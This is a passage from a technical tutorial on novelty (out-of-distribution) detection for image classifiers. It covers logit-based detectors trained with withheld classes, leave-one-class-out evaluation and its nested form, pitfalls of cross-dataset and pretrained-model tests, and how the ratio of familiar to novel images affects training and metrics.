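The 28 classifiers are needed only to fit the detector. After that, each new image goes through the original classifier once, and the detector adds almost no computation.

Each class is withheld from seven of the 28 classifiers and used to train the other 21. Cat images are therefore labeled novel for some classifiers and known for others, so learning to recognize cats doesn't help the detector. It has to learn how the logits differ when a classifier wasn't trained on the image's class.

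The method assumes that the scores of the withheld classes are distributed much like those of truly novel classes, as Vinokurov and Weinshall state for their own version. They plotted both distributions for CIFAR-100 and found them similar. This supports the assumption for novel classes from the same dataset, but it is little evidence for other kinds of novelty, such as rocks and leaves in a collection of insects.

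Bahat and Shakhnarovich label a familiar image as novel if the classifier gives it the wrong class, on the grounds that a system should reject both misclassified and novel images. Their classifiers were right only 55–60% of the time. In the final test, which had equal numbers of images per class, about 20 in 100 images came from the novel classes and another 34 or so were misclassified familiar images. A detector could therefore do well on this test mainly by detecting misclassified familiar images. A detector meant only for novel classes would need those images labeled as familiar, which makes the task harder.

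They also describe an extension that runs five altered copies of the image through the classifier: flipped, blurred, in gray, with higher contrast, and with adjusted brightness. The detector receives the logits of all six versions, each arranged in the order that sorts the original's logits. Each position therefore refers to the same class in every version, so the detector can compare that class's logits across versions. In the test with novel classes, the method's clear gain over the MSP came entirely from these copies.

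### The cost of retraining

Training 28 small classifiers is practical. Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained them in parallel, for two hours each. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes, and 100 classes give 4,950 pairs.

Training doesn't require withholding every combination of classes. Vinokurov and Weinshall withhold about a tenth of the classes at a time, using 27 such splits for CIFAR-100 and 40 for Caltech-256, a set of photographs in roughly 250 classes. They fit a separate SVM for each split, and the novelty score is the number of SVMs that vote "novel". An SVM has no vote if the predicted class was among those withheld from its classifier, because it was trained to label that class novel. Unlike the procedure with a single pooled detector, this one needs all the extra classifiers at test time, because each SVM takes its input from its own classifier.

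They prove that enough SVMs can make the error arbitrarily small if the votes are independent given the image's class. That condition seems far from true, because all the SVMs classify the same image using the same two features. In their experiments, cutting the number of SVMs to five made the results only slightly worse.

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, divide the classes into groups that don't overlap and withhold one group at a time. For CIFAR-100 they use five groups of 20 classes, so five classifiers are enough to withhold every class once. They use the withheld images to train the classifier itself, not a separate detector, with a loss that pushes it to spread its probabilities more evenly on them than on familiar images. The same division would also work for a detector on logits.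 Dividing eight classes into pairs would require four extra classifiers, instead of 28 to withhold every possible pair, but the detector would have fewer combinations to learn from.

### Images the classifier has not seen

The familiar examples for the detector must be images that the classifier didn't train on, because training images get unusually high logits. Suppose the top logit averages 12 on the training images, 9 on new images of familiar classes and 6 on novel classes. A detector fitted to the training images and the novel ones would put its boundary around 9, and would then flag about half of all new images of familiar classes. The boundary would be around 7.5 if the detector were fitted to new images of familiar classes instead of the training images.

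The familiar-class images used to fit the detector must be ones the classifier was not trained on, because it was not trained on the images of withheld classes either. If the familiar images come from the classifier's training set, the detector partly learns to tell images the classifier has seen from images it hasn't. This error is hard to notice because the detector appears to perform very well on the data used to fit it.

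Bahat and Shakhnarovich fit their detectors on part of the validation set and evaluate them on the rest. Vinokurov and Weinshall split the images of each class into three sets. For CIFAR-100, they use 500 images per class to train the classifier, 50 to fit the SVMs and 50 for testing. For Caltech-256, they use 60 per class to train the classifier and 10 to fit the SVMs. So few images can be enough to fit a detector with two features, but probably not one with 100 inputs.

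### When the number of classes changes

In the STL-10 procedure, the extra classifiers have six logits and the original has eight, so a detector trained on all six can't take the original's eight as input. If the logits are in fixed class order, the third input may also be the logit for "car" in one classifier and "cat" in another. Sorting the logits by size gives each position the same meaning for every classifier, and keeping only the top few makes every list the same length. Bahat and Shakhnarovich keep 5 logits for STL-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

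Truncation also gives the detector fewer weights to fit. It may discard little useful information, since Liang, Hou and colleagues found that the lowest logits overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images and mostly add noise.

The gap between the top two logits tends to shrink as classes are added, because each additional class is another chance for a high runner-up. A detector trained on six-class classifiers may therefore give images novelty scores that are slightly too high when it is applied to the eight-class classifier. This error should be smaller when the withheld classes are a small part of the total. Resetting the threshold using the original classifier's logits for familiar validation images is an easy way to correct it.

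### One-class SVMs

The SVMs so far need examples of both kinds. A *one-class SVM* needs only familiar ones. It looks for a region that contains most of the familiar examples and treats everything outside as novel. With an RBF kernel, its novelty score is

s(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The sum is large when x lies close to many familiar examples, and ρ is the cutoff. Scikit-learn returns +1 for familiar and −1 for novel, so the sign needs reversing to match the convention here.

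The two kinds of SVM can disagree about the same image. Suppose the top logit of familiar images lies between 7 and 12, and a new image has a top logit of 20. The two-class detector from the example above would classify the image as familiar with high confidence. A one-class SVM would flag it as novel, because no training example has a top logit near 20. The one-class SVM learns where the familiar examples lie, but not in which direction novel ones tend to differ.

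One-class SVMs have mostly performed poorly on the outputs and features of deep networks. Vinokurov and Weinshall trained one on the classifier's unsorted confidences, and its AUROC was 0.49 on CIFAR-100 and 0.52 on Caltech-256, about the same as guessing. Their own two-class method reached 0.68 on both datasets. Using features from an earlier layer of a pretrained network raised the one-class SVM's result on Caltech-256 only to 0.54.

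In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested an SVM on scenes from a modified version of the game Minecraft, in which some images contain a new type of object. They used the features just before the logits, and could fit the SVM to only 10,000 images because the method scales badly. Its AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the best method and 0.55 for an ensemble of five classifiers.

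Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, found that a one-class SVM on the classifier's features did so much worse than ordinary confidence scores that they left out the numbers. They suggest the cause may be the number of familiar classes, since the method is usually applied to only one. This is plausible because the features of a hundred classes form many separate clusters, and a region loose enough to hold them all can easily include the space between them, where novel images may fall.

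At least one result points in the other direction. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports substantially better detection than rival methods from a one-class classifier trained on the output of an early layer. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, so this approach may work better for images in a different style than for a new class photographed in the same way as the old ones.

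## How does leave-one-class-out testing work?

We can withhold a class to test a detector as well as to fit one. In leave-one-class-out testing, we train a classifier on all classes except one, measure how well the detector flags images of the missing class, and repeat this for every other class. The test needs only an ordinary labelled dataset. It works for both simple scores such as the MSP and trained detectors, although a trained detector needs a second round of withholding.

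### The procedure

A dataset with K classes takes K classifiers:

1. Choose a class k and remove all its images from the training and validation data.
2. Train a new classifier on the other K − 1 classes, starting from random weights.
3. Compute the novelty score of held-out test images from all K classes.
4. Count the images of class k as novel and the others as familiar, and compute the AUROC or the average precision.
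5. Repeat steps 1–4 for each class, and report all K results as well as their mean.

With cats, dogs and trucks, the results might look like this (invented numbers):

| Withheld class | The classifier's classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, truck | 0.62 |
| Dog | cat, truck | 0.66 |
| Truck | cat, dog | 0.97 |

The mean is 0.75, but no class has a result near it. The detector flags trucks well and cats poorly, which matters a lot if the novel classes are likely to be animals.

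Each AUROC should use scores from only one classifier. Pooling the scores from all three would mean comparing images scored by different networks, whose logits may have different overall levels.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. Each of the ten classifiers therefore trains on 45,000 images, and each test has 1,000 novel images and 9,000 familiar ones. Random guessing gives an average precision of about 10%, which is the share of test images that are novel.

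To test class k as a novel class, we have to train a classifier on only the other K − 1 classes. Training one classifier on all K classes and then deleting the logit for class k would be faster, but class k wouldn't be novel, because the network would already have learned features that separate it from the others. We also have to make every decision about the classifier, such as when to stop training, without looking at images of class k.

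Training the network on the class that is supposed to be novel can reverse a test's result. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that counted memos as novel although the network had trained on them. The detector measured each document's distance from the training documents, which included memos. Its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing, because it ranked the memos as more familiar than new documents from the other classes. When Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC for the same class rose to 0.911. This detector didn't use logits, but the same mistake would spoil a test of MaxLogit, since the classifier would have a logit for memos.

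Balachandran also proposes a check for this mistake that needs no retraining. The tester fits a linear classifier to the network's features using the labels "familiar" and "novel". If this classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly while detectors fitted without those labels do badly, the supposedly novel class was probably in the training data. The check detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 tests without leaks. These 52 tests shared networks and datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 52 independent tests would be.

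### Where the test came from

In 2014, Jain, Scheirer and Boult described *cross-class validation* in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition using Probability of Inclusion*. This method leaves some classes out of training but includes them in testing. They illustrated it with MNIST, where a standard SVM classifies about 98% of the digits correctly when trained on all ten. Its accuracy drops sharply when the test includes digits missing from training, because it labels each of them as one of the digits it was trained on.

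Vinokurov and Weinshall used a version of this test for datasets with many classes. They ran ten experiments, each with a different tenth of the classes set aside as novel. For CIFAR-100, this means ten classes at a time, so ten experiments are enough to cover all 100.

Dhifli and Diallo (2016), in *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe*, described the general method, which they call leave-P-class-out cross-validation. It removes P randomly chosen classes and splits the remaining images into several parts. Each part serves once as the familiar test images while the classifier trains on the others, and every test also includes all images of the removed classes. The process is then repeated with another random choice of P classes. Dhifli and Diallo used ten choices and five parts, so each value of P took 50 rounds of training. On a set of 1,797 small images of digits,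 they raised P from 0 to 8, and an ordinary SVM performed worse as P rose.

Setting P = 1 and going through all the classes instead of a random selection gives leave-one-class-out testing, except that the mix of test images differs. Adding *all* the images of the removed class makes over a third of the images in each digit test novel, compared with a tenth in the CIFAR-10 procedure above.

Ahmed and Courville argued that leave-one-class-out should be the default test for object recognition. They cite two 2018 papers on anomaly detection that had already used it, but found that most researchers still tested on separate datasets. They assume that in practical uses, the unfamiliar images differ in what they show, are rare and important to catch, and nobody has examples of them in advance. For example, a website that identifies animals from users' photographs should send a photograph of a possible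 new species to an expert instead of labeling it as a known one.

The test has since been used beyond images. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies it to a model for tabular data. The paper uses the highest predicted probability as the score and tests on equal numbers of familiar and novel samples.

In anomaly detection, the same name can refer to a different test. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, also withhold one class, but they merge the others into a single "normal" class and discard their labels. A detector trained this way isn't trained to tell a cat from a dog, and it has no class logits for computing an MSP. Liznerski and colleagues cite Ahmed and Courville for this benchmark, although the latter keep the labels. They also note that methods with access to the labels usually do better, so results from the two tests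 aren't comparable.

### The case against a second dataset

A cross-dataset test takes much less work, since it needs only one classifier and a folder of other pictures. Ahmed and Courville object that the other pictures differ in too many ways. They come from different cameras and were compressed and selected differently. A detector can respond to any of these differences without detecting that the object is new.

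To show how little information a detector needs, they built one that uses no information about objects. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values in each color channel of the CIFAR-10 images, and flags images whose pixel values are improbable under that mixture. The table gives its average precision on five standard cross-dataset tests and on leave-one-class-out.

| Unfamiliar images | Average precision |
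|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN (scenes), resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.2% |
| Withheld CIFAR-10 classes, mean of ten | 11.2% |

The pixel detector is nearly perfect on four of the five cross-dataset tests, but on withheld classes it is barely better than the 10% that guessing would give. The cropped LSUN pictures are the exception among the cross-dataset tests because many are patches of nearly uniform color, whose pixel values are ordinary for CIFAR-10. Ahmed and Courville found that flagging pictures with few edges gives about 87.5% on the cropped LSUN pictures.

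This experiment shows that a high score on these tests is not evidence that a detector recognizes new objects, though it doesn't prove that logit-based detectors rely on pixel statistics. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) raises the same concern, attributing an inflated gain in detection to the identity of the datasets.

Overlapping labels cause a separate problem. TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so the test penalizes a detector for correctly accepting a picture of a dog. This also happens with larger datasets. According to Balachandran, a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half the images in some widely used tests for ImageNet classifiers contain objects from the familiar classes.

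Researchers have since cleaned several of these datasets by hand, but cleaning doesn't remove the differences in style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) instead takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's validation set. It compares benchmarks using one strong classifier and the best of 21 detectors for each benchmark. Each detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. The detectors missed 1.2% of a popular set of plant photographs, and 17–19% of the images in two benchmarks designed to avoid overlapping labels. They missed more than three times that share of the images from ImageNet itself. The shared source may not be the only reason, since those images could be harder in other ways.

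Cross-dataset tests still have some value. Ahmed and Courville accept them as a very preliminary check, and a detector that can't tell house numbers from animals isn't ready for use. These tests also make it harder to train on the "novel" class by accident. When Balachandran ran the check for leaked classes on 24 standard pairs of datasets, it flagged one, which is known to be difficult.

### Results for CIFAR-10 and STL-10

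Ahmed and Courville trained three classifiers for each withheld class and tested the MSP and ODIN on both datasets. STL-10 has a monkey class instead of CIFAR-10's frog class. The table shows average precision in percent, and guessing would give about 10% in every row.

| Withheld class | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, ODIN | STL-10, MSP | STL-10, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 43.3 | 48.2 | 19.2 | 23.5 |
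| Automobile | 14.1 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 16.1 |
| Bird | 46.6 | 50.6 | 29.1 | 33.5 |
| Cat | 38.1 | 39.0 | 25.2 | 27.9 |
| Deer | 49.1 | 53.0 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
| Dog | 25.4 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Frog | 40.9 | 42.2 | – | – |
| Horse | 36.2 | 36.8 | 21.3 | 22.2 |
| Monkey | – | – | 23.7 | 22.0 |
| Ship | 28.4 | 30.6 | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| Truck | 27.2 | 28.0 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| **Mean** | **34.9** | **36.6** | **21.1** | **22.3** |

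On CIFAR-10, the MSP does more than three times as well at detecting deer as automobiles, which it hardly detects. The classifiers trained without automobiles still classified images from the other nine classes correctly 96% of the time.

The STL-10 results are lower for nearly every class. One likely cause is that the STL-10 classifiers were only 86% accurate, so they probably classified many familiar images with low confidence, and those images then rank among the novel ones.

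ODIN's advantage is small, at 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on STL-10. Ahmed and Courville used the same temperature and pixel shift for it in every run, because they consider it unrealistic to choose these settings using unfamiliar images.

They also tested whether a better classifier makes a better detector. Training the network to predict each image's rotation as well as its class raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 96.0% to 96.8%, but it raised the MSP's mean average precision from 34.9% to 40.2%. Average precision for cats rose from 38% to 53%. Covering a random patch near the center of each training image also raised accuracy slightly, to 96.3%, but mean average precision fell to 34.4%. That drop is within the variation between runs, so it shows only that higher accuracy doesn't always improve detection.

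CIFAR-10 classes are mostly very different from each other. Ahmed and Courville also made five groups of similar classes from ImageNet, to reflect uses such as identifying species, and ran the same test within each group. The table gives the results for the MSP.

| Group | Classes | Guessing | Mean | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | Bloodhound, 16.4% | Bluetick, 34.4% |
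| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | Ambulance, 11.1% | Model T, 26.8% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | Green snake, 12.4% | Water snake, 24.5% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | *Argiope aurantia*, 13.0% | Black widow, 29.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | Coral fungus, 25.4% | Stinkhorn, 52.4% |

The result for the spider *Argiope aurantia* is worse than guessing, because its photographs tended to get a higher MSP than those of the spiders the classifier had trained on. The mean for spiders doesn't show this. The results for single classes are rough, though, because each class has only 50 test images.

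### Testing a trained detector

A trained detector needs novel examples, and these must not come from the class we test it on. Suppose we withhold cats, fit a logistic detector using half of the cat images as novel examples, and test it on the other half. The detector could learn that this classifier gives cats a fairly high logit for "dog" and low logits for everything else. It would then do well on the remaining cats, but we would learn very little about whether it can flag rabbits.

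Using the test class only to choose settings is a subtler leak. If we try five kernel widths for an SVM and keep whichever works best on cats, the reported result is too good, even if the fitting data contained no cats. Published methods often have some form of this problem. Vyas and colleagues withheld familiar classes to train their classifiers, but after each pass through the data they used a small validation set of unfamiliar images to decide which version of the network to keep. Dhifli and Diallo searched for the best size of their class boundaries separately for each number of withheld classes, apparently using the test results themselves. This made little difference, since a fixed size did almost as well.

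The solution is to nest one leave-one-class-out loop inside another. For each test class k:

1. Train an outer classifier on the other K − 1 classes.
2. For each remaining class j, train an inner classifier without k *and* without j.
3. Run held-out images of every class except k through this inner classifier. Label the logits of class j "novel" and the rest "familiar".
4. Pool the logits from all K − 1 inner classifiers and fit one detector to them.
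5. Apply the detector to the outer classifier's logits for new test images of all K classes, including k.

When the test class is cat, no cat image has influenced the outer classifier, the inner classifiers or the detector. Each of the other classes, such as dog or truck, serves in turn as a stand-in novel class.

For ten classes, there are ten outer classifiers. Each test class also needs nine inner classifiers, but each inner classifier is shared by two test classes. For example, when cat is the test class, we take the classifier trained without cats and dogs, label its logits for dog images "novel", and leave out its logits for cat images. When dog is the test class, we use the same classifier and do the reverse. There are therefore 10 × 9/2 = 45 distinct inner classifiers, and 55 classifiers in total. In general, K classes require K(K + 1)/2 classifiers.

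The inner classifiers have eight logits and the outer ones have nine, so the detector needs one of the fixes from the previous section, such as sorting the logits and keeping the top few.

We can choose the detector's settings without training more classifiers. With cat as the test class, we set aside one stand-in, say dog, and fit detectors with different settings to the logits from the other eight inner classifiers, leaving out any dog images. We then test these detectors on the classifier trained without cats or dogs. We repeat this for each of the nine stand-ins, pick the settings with the best average performance, and fit the final detector to all the data.

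Bahat and Shakhnarovich follow the same principle with a single outer split, fitting the detector without the two STL-10 classes used in their final test. Vinokurov and Weinshall combine both loops. They set aside a tenth of the classes for the test, then withhold further classes from the rest. Shafaei and colleagues apply the principle to whole datasets in their OD-test, which fits a detector on one outlier dataset and tests it on another.

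Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, test detectors that take logits as input. They keep four classes out of the classifier's training, fit the detector with three of them as novel examples, and test it on the fourth. They repeat this so that each of the four is the test class once. This design requires training only one classifier, but all four results depend on the same familiar classes.

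### Random splits

Another common test splits the classes at random, for example into six familiar and four novel CIFAR-10 classes, and averages the results over several splits. Researchers typically use about five of the 210 possible splits of this kind. With five splits, each class has an 8% chance of never being novel. Leave-one-class-out testing treats every class as novel exactly once, but requires training ten classifiers instead of five.

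If four novel classes have equally many images, their combined AUROC is the mean of the four separate ones, because a random novel image is equally likely to come from each class. Leave-one-class-out testing differs from a random split mainly in which classes the classifier has learned. In leave-one-class-out, a classifier that has never seen dogs has always seen cats, so a dog can get a high logit for "cat". In a random split with dog among the novel classes, cat is also novel a third of the time. The classifier then has no "cat" logit, and the dog may be easier to detect. But a classifier with only six classes has had less reason to learn detailed features, which could make detection harder.

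The two tests can therefore give different results for the same detector, and neither is the correct one. Leave-one-class-out resembles a situation in which the classifier covers nearly every class that appears. In the stream project, most species are unlisted, so withholding most of the classes makes more sense. Random splits can do this and can also show how performance changes as the number of novel classes grows.

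Using only one split is risky. Ahmed and Courville point out that people usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand, because the snakes are small, and race cars on a track. If a class like this is the novel one in the only split, a detector may score well by detecting the hand or the track. Leave-one-class-out testing doesn't remove such clues, but it limits each one's effect to one of the K results.

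### Cost and uncertainty

Retraining takes the most computation. Ahmed and Courville trained 30 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for each training method, each with 200 passes through the data on four graphics processors. Their five ImageNet groups contain 43 classes, so three runs per class add 129 classifiers per method. The full ImageNet would need a thousand classifiers for a single run, and half a million for the nested design. Withholding classes in groups keeps the number manageable. Ten groups need 10 classifiers for a simple score and 55 for a trained detector, however many classes there are.

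The K results also aren't independent. Any two of the ten CIFAR-10 classifiers share eight of their nine training classes, and each test image counts as familiar in nine of the ten tests. Ahmed and Courville give the MSP's mean on CIFAR-10 as 34.9% ± 0.4, where the ± 0.4 covers only variation between repeated training runs. The standard deviation between classes is about 11 points, so a different set of ten classes could easily have a mean several points higher or lower.

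Comparisons between detectors are more reliable than the means, because both detectors are tested on the same classes. ODIN beat the MSP on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and on seven of the ten STL-10 classes, one of them by only 0.02 points. ODIN therefore plausibly has a small advantage, at least on these two datasets.

The result for a class also depends on which other classes are in the dataset. Automobiles are probably hard to detect in CIFAR-10 partly because the classifier has trained on trucks, which resemble them. If the dataset had no trucks, the same detector might do much better on the same pictures. Resemblance can't be the full explanation, since trucks are easier to detect than automobiles even though the classifier trains on automobiles when trucks are left out.

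In the extreme case, the withheld class overlaps so much with the others that the test stops making sense. Balachandran cites 2026 work by Ascarate and colleagues, who found that scores can then collapse or even reverse. Balachandran's experiments on text include a milder case. With a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware withheld, every detector that had no novel examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier with access to the labels reached 0.88, so the posts did differ from the rest in a way the detectors missed. Ahmed and Courville dropped a group of beetles from their benchmark because "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" sometimes overlapped. The Semantic Shift Benchmark of Vaze and colleagues grades novel classes by how closely they resemble the familiar ones.

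### Pretrained networks

Many classifiers today start from a network already trained on a much larger collection of images, which is then *fine-tuned* on the classes of interest. This undermines leave-one-class-out testing if the larger collection contains the withheld class. For example, pretraining on ImageNet includes thousands of labelled images of dogs. If we then fine-tune the network on CIFAR-10 without the dog class, it has no output for dogs, but it already has features that distinguish dog breeds.

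Li and colleagues found signs of this effect in 2025, when they tested 54 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD. Its novel classes come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some of the classifiers were pretrained on. The AUROC was much higher for the best of these, although their accuracy on the familiar classes was close to that of other strong classifiers. This fits the idea that they benefited from having seen the "novel" classes. But ImageNet-21K is also more varied, and Li and colleagues argue that varied pretraining helps a network recognize new classes in general. To separate the two explanations, one would have to pretrain two copies of the same network on equally large and varied collections, only one of which contains the novel classes.

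Balachandran's corrected 2026 result for memos has a similar weakness. The networks were fine-tuned from LayoutLMv3, a model pretrained on documents. Deleting the memos from the fine-tuning data removed their labels, but the model may well have seen memos during pretraining. The rise from 0.326 to 0.911 shows the effect of cleaning the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show how well the detector would do on a kind of document that was absent from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

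Earlier exposure to the held-out class is hardest to rule out for models such as CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Liznerski and colleagues tested CLIP on CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. It reached an AUROC of 0.985 without any training on CIFAR-10, given only the name of the normal class. They call it "at least questionable" whether tests with pretrained models are sound, and they left three other methods out of their ImageNet comparison because those methods start from networks trained on ImageNet. They are less worried about CLIP, because its developers found that removing images that overlapped with their test data barely changed its average performance. This is only partly reassuring, because removing overlapping images is a much weaker step than removing a whole class, and CLIP has almost certainly seen other pictures of airplanes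 with the word "airplane" in the caption.

If the network saw the withheld classes during pretraining, the effect on the test depends on what the detector is for. The test is still realistic if the classifier in use has the same pretraining and the novel images will show everyday things such as rabbits, because the network will have seen those too. If the novel images will show an undiscovered species of insect, which the network can't have seen, the test will probably overstate how well the detector works. Training from scratch, as Ahmed and Courville did, avoids the problem but gives up the better features that pretraining provides. The alternative is to withhold classes that are missing from the pretraining data, which is possible only if someone can search that data.

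## How does the ratio of familiar to novel images change the result?

Withholding one CIFAR-10 class from training leaves a test set of 9,000 familiar images and 1,000 novel ones. A detector that never flags anything classifies 90% of them correctly. The prevalence (the fraction of images that are novel) is 10% only because the dataset has ten classes of equal size. The same test on CIFAR-100 has a prevalence of 1%, and the prevalence in actual use could be anything. Prevalence affects some measures of a detector's performance but not others. The ratio in the training data, however, changes the detector itself.

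### Balancing the test set

The simplest remedy is to test on all 1,000 novel images and only 1,000 of the familiar ones. The detector that never flags anything now scores 50%, and so does one that flags everything. In a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the share of novel images that the detector flags and the share of familiar images that it accepts.

The 1,000 familiar images should come evenly from the nine familiar classes, with 111 from each and one more from any of them. Taking the first 1,000 from a file sorted by class would be a bad mistake, since they would all show the same kind of object. A random draw is much better, but the number from each class would still typically be off by about nine, which affects the false alarm rate because some classes cause more false alarms than others. Sampling evenly removes this variation. Every detector in a comparison should also get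 the same images.

One can also keep all 10,000 images and give each familiar one a weight of 1/9. On average, this gives the same balanced accuracy as using only 1,000 familiar images, but with less noise. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.3 percentage points with 9,000 familiar images and 0.9 with 1,000.

Sampling the familiar classes evenly assumes that they are equally common in use. In a stream sample of insects, a few familiar classes might make up most of the specimens. Weighting each class by its frequency would then give a more realistic false alarm rate.

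### Balancing the training set

The ratio of familiar to novel images in the test set affects only the detector's measured performance, while the ratio in the data used to train a detector affects its decisions. We can choose the two ratios separately, for example by training a detector on equal numbers of familiar and novel images and testing it on a set where one image in ten is novel.

The fitting data usually start out unbalanced. In the nested leave-one-class-out test on CIFAR-10, each inner classifier produces logits for images from one novel class and eight familiar ones.

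To see what this does, take a logistic detector with a single feature, the top logit. Suppose the top logit follows a bell curve with a mean of 9 for familiar images and 6 for novel ones, and a standard deviation of 1.5 for both (invented numbers). With equal numbers of each, the fitted log-odds of "novel" are

s = 10 − 1.33 ℓₘₐₓ

and the boundary, where s = 0, is at 7.5. With nine familiar images per novel one, the log-odds are lower by log 9, or 2.20, for every image. The boundary moves down to 5.85, which is below the average novel image.

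| Fitting data | Boundary | Novel images flagged | Familiar images flagged | Accuracy, half novel | Accuracy, one in ten novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 7.5 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Nine familiar per novel | 5.85 | 46% | 2% | 72% | 93% |

When one image in ten is novel, the second detector makes the fewest errors possible with this feature. It does so by missing more than half of the novel images, so it is a poor choice if the goal is to find them.

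Reweighting corrects the shift. When we multiply the loss on each novel image by nine, the two groups count equally in total and the boundary returns to 7.5. Dropping familiar images until the numbers match has a similar effect but wastes data. Neither method adds information about novel images, because there are still only a hundred of them.

The ratio affects an SVM a little differently, because images on the correct side of the margin have no hinge loss. If the two groups are well separated and the penalty on the weights is small, extra copies of the familiar images change nothing. If the groups overlap, the more numerous familiar images push the boundary towards the novel side. In the extreme case, the SVM labels every image familiar, with a score of −1. The average hinge loss is then 1 when half the images are novel, but only 0.2 when one in ten is. Multiplying the hinge loss on novel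 images by nine again balances the two groups.

In the example with the top logit, the imbalance changed only the constant in s, so the ranking of the images and the AUROC stayed the same. A threshold set from familiar validation images would cancel the shift. With several features, the ratio can also change their relative weights, especially if a straight boundary fits the data poorly. This may change the ranking, which resetting the threshold can't undo.

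### Correcting a detector for a known prevalence

If we know the prevalence p in use, we can correct the probabilities of a logistic detector fitted on equal numbers without refitting it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an image is novel are the sum of two parts. One measures how much more common such logits are among novel images than among familiar ones, and the other is log(p/(1 − p)). The second part is zero when p is one half, so a detector fitted on equal numbers has learned only the first. The corrected log-odds are therefore

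s + log(p/(1 − p))

For an image with s = 2, the correction gives:

| Prevalence | Correction | Corrected log-odds | Probability of "novel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −0.20 | 45% |
| 1% | −4.60 | −2.60 | 7% |

If the fitting data had a different prevalence q, we also subtract log(q/(1 − q)). An SVM's score isn't a log-odds, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly.

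At a prevalence of 10%, flagging every image whose corrected probability exceeds one half puts the boundary back at 5.85. But one half is the right cutoff only if a missed novel image is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, a cutoff of 10% minimizes the expected loss, and the boundary returns to 7.5. Balanced fitting can therefore be a reasonable choice even when novel images are rare.

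The correction assumes that only the proportion of novel images changes, while the logits within each group keep the same distribution. This is doubtful for novel images, since the novel classes encountered in use may look quite different from the stand-ins.

Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2024), in *EOL*, build an expected ratio of familiar to novel images into a detector for classifiers that learn each class from only five images. They use a parameter b, between 0 and 1, in both the detector's log-odds and the weights in its loss. The best value of b was about 0.3 when 20% of the test images were novel, 0.5 at 50% and 0.7 at 80%.

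### Which measures depend on prevalence?

The true positive rate uses only novel images and the false positive rate only familiar ones, so changing the size of either group leaves both rates the same on average, along with the ROC curve and the area under it. According to *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021), the drawback of ROC curves is that they reveal little about how often an image flagged as novel is actually novel.

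Precision depends on both groups at once. If TPR and FPR are the two rates,

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Take a detector that flags 80% of novel images and 10% of familiar ones, and give it 10,000 images:

| Prevalence | Novel images flagged | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 85% | 50% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 89% | 90% |
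| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | 89.9% | 99% |

The detector is the same in every row. When 1% of the images are novel, someone checking its flags would go through about 13 flagged images for each novel one. Its accuracy rises slightly as its flags become less useful, and in the last two rows it is less accurate than a detector that flags nothing.

*Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) uses a rule of thumb that the false positive rate should be no higher than the dataset's imbalance. If we take imbalance to mean the share of novel images, a detector that catches 80% of them needs a precision of about 45% or more to meet this rule. When 1% of images are novel, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 1%.

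Average precision depends on prevalence because precision does. The six images from the first section had an AUROC of 7/9 and an average precision of 0.81. If we replace each of the three familiar images with nine copies, the prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. Precision stays at 1 at the fox but falls to 2/11 at the horse and 3/12 at the bus, which lowers the average precision to 0.48. The AUROC is still 7/9 because every comparison between a novel and a familiar image now occurs nine times.

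*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, points out that random guessing has an average precision equal to the prevalence. An average precision of 35% is therefore well above chance in the CIFAR-10 test but would be worse than chance in a balanced one.

### Why AUROC can still seem to depend on the ratio

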